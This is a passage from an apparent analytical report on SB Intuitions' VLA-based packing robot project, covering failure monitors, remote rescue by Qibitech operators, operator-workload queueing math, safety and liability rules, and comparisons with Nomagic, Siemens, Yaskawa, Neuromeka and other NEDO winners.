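The last row scales up a small real-robot test from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). A monitor for π0.5 caught 8 of 14 failures on a cup task, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. It caught all six failures involving the second cup but missed all four involving the first, because those attempts stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows how a monitor can miss a whole type of failure.

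The researchers traced part of the problem to the recordings. Their operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9% to 14% of each recording showed what happened after the mistake. In simulation, failed attempts ran to the time limit and the share was about 65%. Monitors trained there on equally few attempts did much better. SB Intuitions' robot will also stop early if its monitor works, so the company may have to let some failed attempts continue in the laboratory to keep the training data useful.

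A better robot also makes the alarms less trustworthy. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate the chance that an alarm is real as

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of cycles that would fail, *d* the share of failures the detector catches and *f* the share of good cycles it stops. In the example, 82% of alarms are real. If the model improved until only 5% of cycles would fail, the same detector would be right just 49% of the time. SB Intuitions would then have reason to raise the threshold.

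### Failures that no alarm can prevent

An early alarm helps only if someone can still save the task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by returning a simulated robot to saved moments in failed runs and retrying from there. In 32 of one VLA model's 66 failures, neither continuing nor a simple scripted recovery had a good chance of success from any moment. A skilled operator could probably save some of these. In failures where continuing did have a good chance of success from some moment, every detector they tested usually raised its alarm after the last such moment.

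A dropped part leaves even less time. A connector that slips from a gripper 80 centimetres above the floor lands in about 0.4 seconds. VLA-TuG took one reading every 0.4 seconds in simulation, so it might get a single reading during the fall, and the arm could do nothing useful with it. A monitor can prevent this kind of failure only by recognising the bad grip before the robot lifts the part. Some failures, such as a bag's weak seam splitting or a cable's worn clip giving way, give no visible sign beforehand.

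To gain time, *ReAP* (2026) estimates the consequences of a planned movement before the robot carries it out. This could help with a grip that is about to slip, if the model can predict contact well enough. It would not help with a hidden defect in the material.

Other failures leave an operator plenty of time to respond. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that miss an object, then carry their empty grippers to the destination and open them as if they had delivered it. The object is still where it was, so an operator can start again even after a late alarm. SB Intuitions could get more value from its monitor by counting how often its robot fails in each way than by improving one overall detection score.

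Automatic recovery remains difficult even when the alarm is early. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites a study in which Soddy and colleagues predicted a VLA model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably improved success. Remote operators may do better because they can judge what went wrong.

### Whether stopping is safe

NEDO's summary promises a "safe" autonomous stop but does not define one. A robot that freezes with a cable stretched between its arms keeps pulling on it. If it opens its grippers instead, the cable may spring back or the product may fall. The two arms also have to stop together, because if one stops early, the other can tear a sheet they are both holding. The right response depends on what the robot is holding, so a single stop command may not suit every task.

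Moving the arm away can also make matters worse. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' scripted recovery paused the robot, sometimes lowered and released the object, and then pulled the arm back. It helped one model, but with a deliberately weakened version it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. SB Intuitions will have to test what the robot does after it stops as carefully as the alarm.

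None of these detectors protects people, because they only estimate whether the task will succeed. If someone reaches into the path of a robot that is packing a box correctly, the score might not change. A factory would still need separate protection, such as barriers, sensors that detect people, and limits on speed and force that work even when the learned monitor is wrong.

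## Remote operators who rescue stopped robots: Qibitech and Nomagic

After the failure monitor stops the robot, a remote operator, who may be hundreds of kilometres away, has to rescue the task. If SB Intuitions' model only just meets its completion target, operators will have to rescue three quarters of the tasks it would otherwise fail. They will work through Qibitech's HATS, which stands for Highly Autonomous Teleoperation Service, according to a company profile on the Japanese job site LabBase Plus.

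### From the alert to the handback

HATS seems to have grown out of CRARTS, a system Qibitech developed in fiscal 2020 under a programme of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Qibitech's project report, *高い柔軟性と信頼性を備えた自律移動ロボットを実現する遠隔制御サービスの開発*, describes how CRARTS works. The robot normally works by itself, and onboard software connects it to cloud servers. When it gets stuck, the servers find a free operator, who opens a control page in a web browser, solves the problem and returns the robot to autonomous work. The page changes to suit each robot because an operator may help a different kind each time.

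According to drone.jp, the operator in Qibitech's 2021 office test worked from the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A packing robot's operator would need to see more, and would probably want close-ups from the wrist cameras and a replay of the last few seconds to see how the cable slipped. Camera images also don't show how hard a gripper is squeezing. Mitsubishi Electric's *Enhancing remote operation* describes one remedy, colouring the gripper on the screen more strongly as its force increases.

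The operator can then give the robot a hint or steer it directly. Qibitech designed its service around hints. In one demonstration, an operator edited the map that a Toyota robot uses to judge which areas to avoid, and left the driving to the robot. On a packing line, an operator might similarly click on the end of a cable to show the robot where to grip it, or tell the robot to put a torn sheet aside and take a new one. Giving a hint takes a few seconds, and a slow connection doesn't affect it much. But the VLA model has to be able to use the hint, which usually requires extra training.

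Direct steering gives the operator more freedom, because a person can untangle a cable in a way the model has never learned. It also takes more time and equipment. A mouse can't steer two arms and their grippers, so the operator needs a pair of leader arms or hand controllers. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describes a two-armed system called i-Botics that switches between autonomous work and direct control and gives the operator stereo images and a sense of touch. TNO gives no success rates or rescue times. In its summary for NEDO, SB Intuitions promises "remote intervention" without specifying either method.

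Before handing back control, the operator has to leave the arms and the cable in a position the model can handle, or the robot will soon stop again. The monitor may also need a reset. SAFE-MLP's risk score, for example, can never fall during a task, so a robot with that detector would raise the alarm again as soon as it resumed.

Each rescue records what a skilled person did in a situation the model could not manage. False alarms are also useful, because an operator who looks at the picture and presses "continue" labels it for the next version of the monitor. In 2020, Qibitech planned to offer a framework for learning from operators' decisions. Nippon Steel Texeng, an engineering company that sells remote-controlled robots, says recordings are best when the operator can work naturally and without stress. That could be difficult for someone who has to clear one stopped line while another waits.

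### The record of HATS

Members of a humanoid-robot laboratory founded Qibitech, according to EtherCAT Technology Group's *QibiTech*, but its remote service has mostly been used with wheeled robots. The 2020 demonstrations used the one-armed Toyota robot, several simulated robots and Takumi Clean, the disinfecting robot later used in the office test. The Toyota demonstration concerned the robot's map, so it did not test whether an operator could handle objects with the arm. After the 2021 test, Qibitech planned to extend HATS to transport, security patrols, cleaning and inspection.

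A second LabBase Plus profile now lists arm robots in logistics and manufacturing among the machines that HATS supports, but it does not mention two-armed work. The office test showed only that an alert can reach a distant operator and that the robot can resume afterwards.

In 2020, Qibitech hoped that more than 15,000 robots and other AI systems would use the service within five years. Its plans included camera-based inspection systems, where an operator would decide cases the software could not. The project report, the supplier card and the job profiles name no paying customer and give no number of connected robots, so they do not show how much of this Qibitech has achieved. SB Intuitions is buying useful software for alerts, operator matching and access control, but the two partners probably still have to develop most of the manipulation part.

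### Nomagic's warehouse robots

The Polish company Nomagic provides better evidence of how a VLA model changes how often robots need human help in commercial use. *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's first VLA deployment, at the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron, where its robots pick and pack orders. Nomagic applied the model to the most common situations in which a robot got stuck and called for a person. It says this roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robot.

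Nomagic gave no starting rate. Five interventions an hour instead of ten would still keep people busy, but one every twenty hours instead of every ten might allow a night shift with almost nobody present. The figure also leaves out interventions the robot did not cause, so the total workload may have fallen by less than half. Roland Brack, the retailer's founder, says the robots now run autonomous shifts at night and on Sundays. This suggests interventions are fairly rare, but he gives no number.

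Nomagic runs the VLA model alongside its older, conventional robot software, which catches errors and enforces safety limits. The company admits that the model by itself has not reached 99.9% success, the level its chief executive, Kacper Nowicki, treats as the minimum for use in a customer's warehouse. At 60 attempts an hour, a 99.9% success rate means one failure about every 17 hours.

Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, is much more pessimistic about models like the one SB Intuitions plans. He told Kahn that 80% accuracy, SB Intuitions' target for the model alone, is basically useless in a real warehouse, and that robots often stop being economical if a person has to step in even once an hour.

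But the cost of an intervention depends on how long it takes. A worker who has to leave another job, walk to the robot and clear it could easily spend five minutes on one stop. A remote operator who needs 45 seconds could deal with six or seven stops in that time. Wulfmeier also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Nomagic trains its models on millions of picks a month from robots already at work, an advantage that new competitors lack. His warning is still serious for SB Intuitions, because if its system needs help many times an hour, each rescue has to be very cheap.

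### How many lines one operator can serve

Suppose each line makes 60 attempts an hour and the monitor stops 22% of them, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 packing cycles. That gives 13.2 stops an hour. If a rescue takes 45 seconds, the operator spends

13.2 × 45 = 594 seconds,

or about 10 minutes, on each line every hour. Dividing 60 minutes by 10 gives a simple maximum of six lines.

This maximum would require the lines to stop in turn, each just as the operator finished with the last. Real stops come at irregular times, so two or three lines will sometimes stop together while the operator has nothing to do at other times. Queueing theory offers a way to estimate the effect. Let *S* be the average rescue time and *Z* the average time a line runs between the end of one rescue and the next stop. A line with its own operator stops every 273 seconds on average and spends 45 of them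 stopped, so *Z* is 228 seconds. For an operator with *n* lines,

*R*<sub>n</sub> = *S*(1 + *Q*<sub>n−1</sub>) and *Q*<sub>n</sub> = *nR*<sub>n</sub> / (*Z* + *R*<sub>n</sub>)

where *R*<sub>n</sub> is the average time a line stays stopped, *Q*<sub>n</sub> is the average number of lines stopped at any moment, and *Q*<sub>0</sub> is zero. The first equation adds a line's own rescue to the rescues ahead of it in the queue. The model assumes that stops are random and that some rescues take much longer than others.

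| Lines per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before a rescue | Attempts per line per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 seconds | 60 |
| 2 | 32% | 7 seconds | 58 |
| 3 | 47% | 17 seconds | 57 |
| 4 | 60% | 29 seconds | 54 |
| 5 | 71% | 44 seconds | 52 |
| 6 | 80% | 63 seconds | 49 |

With six lines, a stopped robot waits longer for help than the rescue takes, and each line loses almost a fifth of its output. Three or four lines is more realistic. Even then, a system would miss SB Intuitions' throughput target if it only just met that target with an operator always free.

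If two operators share eight lines, the average wait is about 14 seconds, half of what it would be if each handled four lines alone. Qibitech matches any free operator to any robot, so it gets this benefit, which grows with the number of factories. Sharing helps less when the stops have a common cause. For example, a batch of unusually stiff cable could stop every line in a factory within minutes, leaving the operators with a long queue of especially difficult rescues.

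If a better model halved the stop rate to 11%, as Nomagic halved its interventions, one operator could serve seven lines with an average wait of 33 seconds. Shortening each rescue from 45 seconds to about 22 would also allow seven lines, with a shorter wait, so SB Intuitions has good reason to improve the operator's screen as well as the model.

One operator can handle many more robots of other kinds. NEDO's *マルチベンダー・ロボプラットフォーム「ROBO-HI®」* reports that one operator ran ten delivery robots of two types on busy public roads in Tokyo. But a delivery robot spends most of its time travelling, and a short wait at the kerb causes little delay. A packing robot handles a new object every minute, and when it stops it may hold up everything behind it.

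METI's illustrative split leaves remote operators 20% of tasks, close to the 22% of attempts in this example. But in that split, which METI presented at a NEDO briefing, operators would do their tasks from start to finish. In SB Intuitions' plan, the robot tries everything first and the operator takes over after an alarm. Assigning hard tasks to people from the start would avoid failed attempts and missed alarms, and a factory could schedule those tasks for when an operator was free. This approach would require someone to know in advance which tasks the model cannot do.

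The fixed programs in METI's example may be equally useful to SB Intuitions. If conventional software could reliably do one task in five, such as moving a closed box to a conveyor, the monitor would be needed for only the other four. Stops would fall from 13.2 to about 10.6 an hour, and the operator's work would fall from 10 minutes per line to 8. Nomagic already combines old and new software in one robot, so this would not require a new kind of system.

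### Delay and security

The distance between operator and robot delays every picture and command. ROBOCIP, a Japanese research association for industrial robots, controlled robots between Japan and the United States over the public internet with a delay of about 150 milliseconds, according to NEDO. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 1.5 centimetres in that time, enough to miss a connector. People usually make a small movement and wait for the picture to catch up, which is safe but slow. ROBOCIP also tested how well a large group of volunteers adapted to delay in a simulated welding task. The delay within Japan should be shorter, but a rescue that takes 45 seconds from the next room may still take longer from another city.

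A weak connection also cannot carry video that is both sharp and smooth. An operator looking for the end of a stopped cable needs detail, while one steering the arms needs frequent images. The software could switch between the two during a rescue. Mitsubishi Electric saves data by removing colour and detail from the parts of the image the operator is not looking at.

If the connection breaks while an operator is moving the arms, the robot's own controller has to detect that commands have stopped and bring the arms to a safe halt. According to KISTEC, a public research institute in Kanagawa, a private 5G network can make the wireless connection inside the factory more dependable because it uses licensed radio frequencies and admits only devices with an approved SIM card. The connection from the factory to the operator still depends on another network.

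Remote control also lets an intruder move heavy machinery. Someone who stole an operator's password could damage products or hurt a worker, as well as watch the production line. The closed network that METI gives as an example for foreign robots would help here too, because an intruder who reached the robot could not easily reach anything else. A browser-based service that lets operators work from home is harder to fit into such a network than one run from a guarded control room, so OKI and NSK may well insist on a control room.

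### Restarting a robot near people

People tend to approach a stopped robot. A worker on the line may reach in to pull out the crumpled sheet just as a remote operator decides to resume the task, and cameras aimed at the box may not show the worker's arm.

Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to prevent dangerous contact with a running industrial robot, with a fence or by other means. The rules exempt robots whose motors all have a rated output of 80 watts or less. Since 2013, the labour ministry has also accepted robots without fences if a risk assessment finds that contact would not endanger workers, or if the robot and its installation meet the international standard ISO 10218. When someone enters a robot's range of movement to repair, clean or adjust it, the employer must normally stop the robot and keep others from starting it, for example by locking the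 start switch. A remote operator's "continue" button can also start the robot, so the lock on site has to disable that button too.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, similarly prohibits any other source from starting a robot moving while someone controls it locally through a handheld teaching device. Under machine safety standards, the person who resets a protective stop should also generally be able to see that nobody is in the danger zone. A few cameras may not show enough to confirm this.

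The safest arrangement would therefore let a remote operator resume work after a warning that the task may fail, provided that the fences or the sensors that detect people stayed active throughout. After a safety stop, such as one triggered by an open gate, someone at the machine would have to check the area and reset the robot. This would limit the savings from unmanned nights, because a single safety stop could leave the robot idle until morning.

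The sensors and the stopping function also have to keep working when the internet connection fails. An example from a different kind of machine is Panasonic's mobile robot, whose safe-stop function is certified under IEC 62061, a standard for safety-related control systems. The home-robot company MW, another GENIAC winner, avoids much of the problem by running its robot only where and when no people are present, but that is rarely possible on a line beside human packers.

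### Who is liable

If a Qibitech operator restarted a robot at NSK and the arm injured a worker, four or more companies could share responsibility. NSK, as the employer, has a duty to protect its staff. Qibitech could be liable for its operator's negligence. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, the robot's manufacturer could be liable if a defect caused the injury. The act covers physical products, so it applies to software built into a robot but not to software supplied separately. SB Intuitions' liability under the act may therefore depend on whether it sells a complete robot or only a model that another company installs.

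Damage to production is more likely than injury, and contracts will decide most of those cases. If an operator returns control to the model while the robot has a poor grip on a cable, and the model drops it a second later, both have contributed to the loss. The companies would need a record of who or what controlled the arms at each moment, what the operator could see, and how long the images took to reach the operator. Qibitech's 2020 report listed a contract on responsibility and an operating manual among the steps before a customer could start using its service. The government's AI robotics strategy still lists the division of responsibility as a problem to solve, so the first factories will have to settle much of it themselves.

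### Whether remote help saves labour

Critics argue that remote operation only moves the work to a screen elsewhere. The figures from the packing example partly support this. At 30 seconds a box, a worker packs 120 an hour. One operator with four robot lines would oversee about 217 attempts an hour, and about 208 would succeed at the 95.8% completion rate in the earlier example. That equals the output of 1.7 workers. The factory would save less than half of the labour, and it would still need people to supply materials, maintain the robots and remove failed boxes.

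The result improves quickly as the model does. At an 11% stop rate and seven lines per operator, the same calculation gives more than three workers' output. Recordings from rescues could help improve the model. An operator with four lines would produce almost five hours of recordings in an eight-hour shift, or about 1,150 hours in a 240-day working year. Many would show the same few problems, but those are the ones most worth fixing.

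Moving the work can be useful even when it saves few hours. A factory in a depopulated region may be unable to hire anyone for the night shift, but a remote team can cover several such factories at once. Qibitech began with the aim of moving work to people who need it. In its 2020 report, it proposed employing people on low incomes in developing countries as operators, and a summary of the project also mentions people who have to stay at home. If foreign operators earned less than Japanese ones, the service would be cheaper for factories, but part of the saving would come from lower wages rather than automation.

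That plan suits the GENIAC project poorly. Operators abroad would add delay and see images from Japanese production lines, which the government wants to keep from leaking overseas. Operators in Japan would avoid both problems but cost more, so SB Intuitions would depend more on each operator serving many lines.

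## Similar robots tried on factory work: Siemens and Yaskawa

The number of lines one operator can serve depends on how often the robots stop, which is hard to predict from laboratory tests. Two recent projects used VLA models for jobs close to the ones SB Intuitions has chosen. At a Siemens factory in Germany, a robot tucks a soft bag into a package. In Japan, SoftBank and the robot maker Yaskawa Electric had a robot store wire harnesses in a box. A third project, by the South Korean robot company Neuromeka, has the most complete figures from a working production line, but it uses small specialised models instead of a VLA model.

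### A transparent bag at Siemens

At Siemens' equipment factory in Erlangen, the robot has to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a jumbled pile and push it into the space left in a cardboard package. The bag and its contents must end up below the level at which the package closes.

A camera sees the rest of the pile through the bag, so the edges of one bag are hard to tell from those underneath. The accessories inside can slide around when the robot lifts the bag, changing its shape. Even a bag dropped in the right place can keep the package from closing if one corner sticks up.

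The team started from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and improved it in rounds. In each round, they recorded the task, selected the recordings worth keeping, fine-tuned the model and tested it. They then recorded how to recover from the failures they had seen. For example, if the robot often left a corner sticking up, an operator could start from that position and record how to press the corner down.

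By May 2026, the team had collected 2,535 recordings of this one task, totaling ten hours, or about 14 seconds each. If someone needed another 30 seconds to rearrange the bags after each recording, the work would have occupied one station for about 31 hours, or four working days. Most factories could afford that. The engineers' time for sorting the data, retraining the model and testing it again probably costs more.

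Kal Mos, who leads research at Siemens Foundational Technologies, describes a similar process in Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds*. People steer a robot through the same task hundreds of times, and engineers use the recordings to fine-tune a VLA model. Mos says the work is still labour-intensive, and Siemens is focusing on a few narrowly defined jobs.

Models of the same family have done poorly on precise work with less data. *Harness²* (2026) trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and it succeeded in 2, 0 and 5 of 10 attempts. In the first two tasks, the robot had to pass an object between its hands and then align it to within millimetres. The study's own system, in which a vision-language model calls on specialised software tools, succeeded in 9, 9 and 5 attempts with no real-robot demonstrations. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry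 Applications* (2025) found that a fine-tuned π0 completed about 60% of simple grasping tasks. In precise placing, it was off by up to 2.2 centimetres and 12.4 degrees.

One team collected ten hours of data for a single packing task, even though it started from a model with extensive earlier training. Ten hours is therefore a useful benchmark for SB Intuitions' promise to cut the data needed at a new site.

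### SoftBank and Yaskawa's wire harness

The harness demonstration of July 2026 is separate from the GENIAC project, although SoftBank owns SB Intuitions. The July announcements mention neither GENIAC nor SB Intuitions, and Yaskawa is not among the partners in SB Intuitions' plan. SoftBank and Yaskawa were already working together on robots for office buildings in December 2025 (SoftBank, 2025), five months before NEDO opened its call. Yaskawa supplied both the robot and the VLA model.

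In Yaskawa (2026), the company's MOTOMAN NEXT robot had to pick up a wire harness, carry it to a neighbouring box and put it inside. The VLA model only recognised how the harness was lying and chose where to grip it, while conventional control handled the movements it could already perform reliably.

SoftBank provided the computing and a tool that links the steps of training into a loop:

1. The robot works, and the software stores its movements and sensor data.
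2. Once there is enough data, NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate artificial variations of it.
3. The VLA model trains on the real and artificial data in SoftBank's GPU cloud.
4. The software tests the new model in a simulator.
5. A model that meets the criteria goes to the physical robot.
6. The robot works with the new model and collects data for the next round.

The simulator also tests the model on other tasks, to check that the new training has not damaged its basic abilities. But a simulated cable may bend or catch differently from a real one, so a model could pass the test and still fail on the robot. SoftBank does not give the pass mark or compare results in the simulator with results on the robot. The artificial data can show a harness in many more positions, but they help only if the recorded movement still fits the altered scene.

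A SoftBank video compares the arm before and after training. Before training, it hesitated and adjusted its position as it approached the harness. Afterwards, it approached smoothly, gripped the harness firmly and stored it in one continuous sequence. Neither company has published a success rate, a cycle time, the number of harnesses tried or the amount of data used. Yaskawa reports that the system can "stably manipulate" harnesses and that development became much more efficient, but gives no figures for either claim.

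SoftBank also says the AI learns in real time. In the loop above, however, the model changes only after the software has gathered a batch of data, trained on it and run the simulator. SoftBank probably means that the model responds to live camera images.

*Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) reports a 61.1% success rate on a harder harness task, in which a robot presses a cable into three clips on a panel. If the clips were equally difficult and independent, the success rate for each would be about 85%. The paper's model, which learns to predict video and robot movements together, averaged 82.8% over four industrial tasks, compared with 27.6% for π0.5, and the harness was the hardest of the four. SB Intuitions' target of 80% without help would therefore be ambitious for routing cables through clips, but much less so for laying them in a tray.

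At Yaskawa's own new factory, letting robots retry by themselves raised the success rate for a different job, fastening screws, from 99% to more than 99.9%, according to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026). Retrying works well when a failed attempt leaves the parts as they were, but a second attempt may be harder if the first tangled a harness further or tore a cushioning sheet.

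### Five hours on a motor line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at Neuromeka's factory in Pohang. It picked up electric motors, inserted three flexible cables into holes in each motor's circuit board and soldered them in place. The gap between cable and hole was 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. Skilled workers used to do this step by hand.

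A fixed program set the order of the steps and replayed stored movements wherever the situation was predictable. Small learned controllers handled gripping the motor, inserting each cable and guiding the soldering iron. For inserting and soldering, the software gave the controller the position of the target hole and a small image of the area around it, so cables already soldered were less likely to cause errors. If a sensor under the motor detected too much force, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again.

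This design needed very little data:

| Learned part | Recordings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Grip the motor | 8 | 8 min 11 s |
| Insert a cable | 185 | 19 min 34 s |
| Guide the soldering iron | 50 | 3 min 57 s |
| Find the holes in the image | Camera footage | 9 min 7 s |

The recordings include 19 corrections that started from situations in which the first version had failed. These lasted only 54 seconds altogether.

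The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. It took 159 seconds per motor when nobody was in the way, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. Averaged over the whole period, it took 172 seconds per motor, which is 82% of the worker's pace. But the workers rest for ten minutes in every hour, which raises their average to about 169 seconds, so the robot would nearly keep up over a full shift.

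Kim and colleagues report that 322 of 324 cables passed, a 99.4% success rate. Both failures involved the black cable. Each motor has only one black cable, so two motors were faulty and 98.1% of motors were right the first time.

In both failures, the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent and snapped into place. The vibration briefly made it look fully inserted, so the software ended the step. The cable then slipped partly out. Operators found the faults during inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. The engineers later changed the software so that the cable must appear fully inserted for half a second before the robot moves on. SB Intuitions' monitor will need a similar check, because a robot that wrongly registers a success will not stop and call for help.

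The robot also had three longer interruptions, which Kim and colleagues left out of the 5 hours and 10 minutes. Solder jammed in the feeder once, which took 310 seconds to fix, and an operator twice forgot to load cables, which took 16 seconds to fix each time. With the two repairs, unplanned human help came to about seven minutes, far less than in the packing example with 13 stops an hour. A remote operator could not have fixed any of the three interruptions, because each required someone to handle material at the machine. SB Intuitions' factories will need a person nearby for such problems even if the remote service works perfectly.

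Neuromeka also tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the same amount of data. Across 150 attempts at each task, Neuromeka's own controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time, and π0.5 did worse on every task. For inserting cables, π0.5 was also less reliable than conventional camera-guided control. It often gripped the motor at the wrong angle, and changing the written instruction did not direct it to a different hole. This is a fair test of a VLA model fine-tuned on 20 minutes of data, but it doesn't show how well one would perform with the ten hours collected at Siemens.

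The engineers had also tried reinforcement learning on the physical robot. They gave it up because practice repeatedly damaged the tips of the cables and the soldering iron, required a lot of human help and often led to poor solutions. Physical Intelligence's robots practised successfully on laundry and cardboard, which are harder to damage. For SB Intuitions, this suggests that practice on physical robots will be more feasible for packing than for inserting cables into connectors.

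### Working at the pace of a line

In early experiments for *Habilis-β*, models with a high success rate on single attempts quickly got worse when they had to repeat the task, as a robot must during a factory shift. One likely reason is that each new attempt starts from the scene the last one left, while laboratory tests usually start from a tidy one.

Robots can already work long shifts with simple objects. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates, robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* reports a two-week trial at a Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, where a wheeled robot made by Humanoid moved 60 crates an hour for more than eight hours a day. The crates were rigid and came in only two sizes.

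Product changes would be a harder test. Siemens says the Erlangen equipment factory sends out 600 to 1,000 individually packed shipments a day, with different components, box sizes and packaging options. A model trained to put one kind of bag into one kind of package may need new recordings when either changes. Neuromeka's robot repeated the same process on every motor, so its run gives no evidence of how well a robot would handle such changes.

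The car and electronics maker Xiaomi tested a humanoid robot in a car factory at the speed of a moving production line. The robot loaded nuts for three hours on a 76-second cycle, with a 90.2% success rate, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. If each cycle counts as one attempt, it failed four to five times an hour. Four months of further work raised the success rate to 98%, one percentage point below human workers, as TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports. The robot would still fail about once an hour, the point at which Nomagic's chief scientist says robots often stop being economical. The success rate was 90% on two newer tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins.

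A robot that works more slowly than a person can still speed up a factory if it frees that person for other work. Before Neuromeka installed its robot, one operator ran a coating machine, soldered the cables and inspected the motors, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot doing the soldering, these jobs can run at the same time. Kim and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time per motor to between 160 and 176 seconds.

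The same arithmetic gives some support to SB Intuitions' target of half a worker's throughput. A robot that took twice as long as Neuromeka's experienced workers would need 282 seconds per motor, and the stage would still be about 13% faster than before. The 10% margin that Kim and colleagues allow for scheduling would reduce the gain to about 3%. A slow robot therefore makes most sense where the worker beside it has plenty of other useful work to do.

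Safety pauses also slow production. Neuromeka's robot, which worked without a fence, slowed to 70% of its normal speed when a laser-based sensor detected someone nearby and stopped if the person came closer. Kim and colleagues estimate that this added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a simpler method that stops the robot whenever anything comes within a fixed distance. Their monitor is a research prototype without safety certification, so SB Intuitions could not install it as is at OKI or NSK.

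### Adapting a model to a new line

Neuromeka needed about 40 minutes of recordings for its learned controllers, but more than a year of development and on-site work. The engineers tried four approaches to gripping the motor and five to inserting the cable before they had usable controllers. They reduced the data they needed by working out which part of the image mattered for each step and which movements a fixed program could handle.

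Some of this work can be reused at the next site. Neuromeka set up the same soldering process on a different robot by keeping the software's structure and adjusting the fixed positions. It also used the general design for a robot that brushes sauce onto pieces of chicken. Kim and colleagues give no success rates for either example, so they are only weak evidence that a second installation takes little effort.

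SB Intuitions could use part of this approach for its cable work. If a fixed program moved the arms to the cable and carried the result away, the VLA model would have less to learn and fewer chances to fail. Yaskawa divided its harness task in much the same way. Cushioning is harder to divide because a crumpled sheet has no fixed hole or edge for the software to focus on. Kim and colleagues expect tasks without clear steps or visual landmarks to need substantially more data, so the ten hours at Siemens are probably a better guide for cushioning.

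At that rate, three packing tasks on a new line would need 30 hours of recordings. One station could collect them in a little over two working weeks, with the same allowance for rearranging objects as before. If SB Intuitions' model needed half as much data, the factory would save about one week of recording. The factory would save more time if the model also needed fewer rounds of testing and retraining, so SB Intuitions should report the engineers' hours at each new site along with the hours of data.

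## The twelve other robot projects chosen in the same round

SB Intuitions hopes that a modest amount of data will be enough if remote operators deal with the failures. Most of the other winners are trying a different approach, such as a much larger dataset, a sense of touch or a humanoid robot. The table combines NEDO's project summaries with the full titles in its list of winners.

| Developer | Job | Robot | Main published target |
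|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | Picking, sorting and supplying parts | Two-legged humanoid with five-fingered hands | 90% success in familiar conditions, 75% in new surroundings |
| SB Intuitions | Packing, cushioning and cables | Two-armed robot | 95% completion with remote help, 80% without |
| XNOVA | Power-tool work on building sites | Two-armed robot, later a four-legged one | 3,000 hours of recordings |
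| KDDI | Shop and logistics work | Mainly humanoids | 3,500 hours of recordings |
| Telexistence | Repetitive shop and logistics work | Two-armed humanoid | No figure |
| Highlanders | Aligning parts in car factories | Humanoid | No figure |
| Hitachi Construction Machinery | Clearing rocks, digging and loading | Hydraulic excavator | No figure |
| FastLabel | Inspection rounds in power plants | Four-legged robot that can handle objects | 90% success on each task in a test environment |
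| Preferred Networks and Preferred Robotics | Indoor transport and cleaning | Mobile robots | AI and site staff take over 90% of the setup work |
| MW | Housework | Two-armed robot on a ceiling rail | 90% success on five chores |
| Muso Action | Warehouse picking and loading sorters | Arm on a slider | 1 million recordings a year |
| Mercari | Inspecting and listing second-hand shoes | Two-armed robot | No figure |
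| ugo | Assembling ugo's own robots | Two-armed semi-humanoid | At least 70% success |

Four projects target shops and warehouses, three target factories, and Atom's project targets both. Six use robots that are at least partly human in shape. These robots can work at shelves and benches made for people, but they use more power. Muso Action expects its sliding arm to run on 400 watts, compared with 1,500 for a humanoid.

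### Hours collected and hours promised

Atom and MW each aim to collect 150,000 hours of recordings by September 2029, fifteen times as many as SB Intuitions plans to collect, though they have given themselves three years. Atom aims to collect 10,000 hours from 30 robots by August 2027, so its first-year target is about the same as SB Intuitions' total. It opened a data collection centre in Tokyo in August, two weeks before NEDO announced the winners (Cloud Watch, 2026). MW plans to collect 50,000 hours a year from 50 booths, or about four hours per booth on each of 240 working days.

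Not all recorded data can be used for training. According to NEDO, AIRoA had cleaned only 18,000 of its 80,000 hours by mid-2026. A group that includes the robot makers Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Yaskawa and FANUC says about 40% of recorded VLA data is usually usable. At that rate, Atom would have to record 375,000 hours to meet its target, which counts only usable hours. SB Intuitions' 10,000 hours might yield about 4,000 usable ones.

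Atom's target is demanding but possible. If it has an average of 115 robots between August 2027 and September 2029, each would need to record about 1,460 hours a year, roughly three quarters of a full-time shift. Atom also needs some of the same robots for trials at customers' sites.

Comparisons between developers go out of date quickly. Hanai's July 2026 comparison uses a π0 figure from 2024, before Physical Intelligence moved to larger datasets. It also lists 200,000 hours for PRIME-1, a model from the company Ambi, and 100,000 hours for AIRoA. The AIRoA figure matches a target in AIRoA's earlier plan, which appears in METI's *AIを用いた汎用ロボット開発加速に向けた学習向けのロボット動作データセットの構築およびロボット基盤モデルへの応用可能性への検証についての調査*. AIRoA's job advertisement *R&D-004 Intern Research Scientist (Robotics)* (2026) describes a later, larger effort to collect a million hours with hundreds of humanoids.

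Hanai's figure of 270,000 hours for Generalist AI was also out of date. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported it in November 2025, when the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, enough to collect SB Intuitions' planned total in about a week. By April 2026, Generalist AI had over half a million hours. Half a million hours is only about 57 years, while Domae describes a gap of about 100,000 years between real-world robot data and the text and images on the internet.

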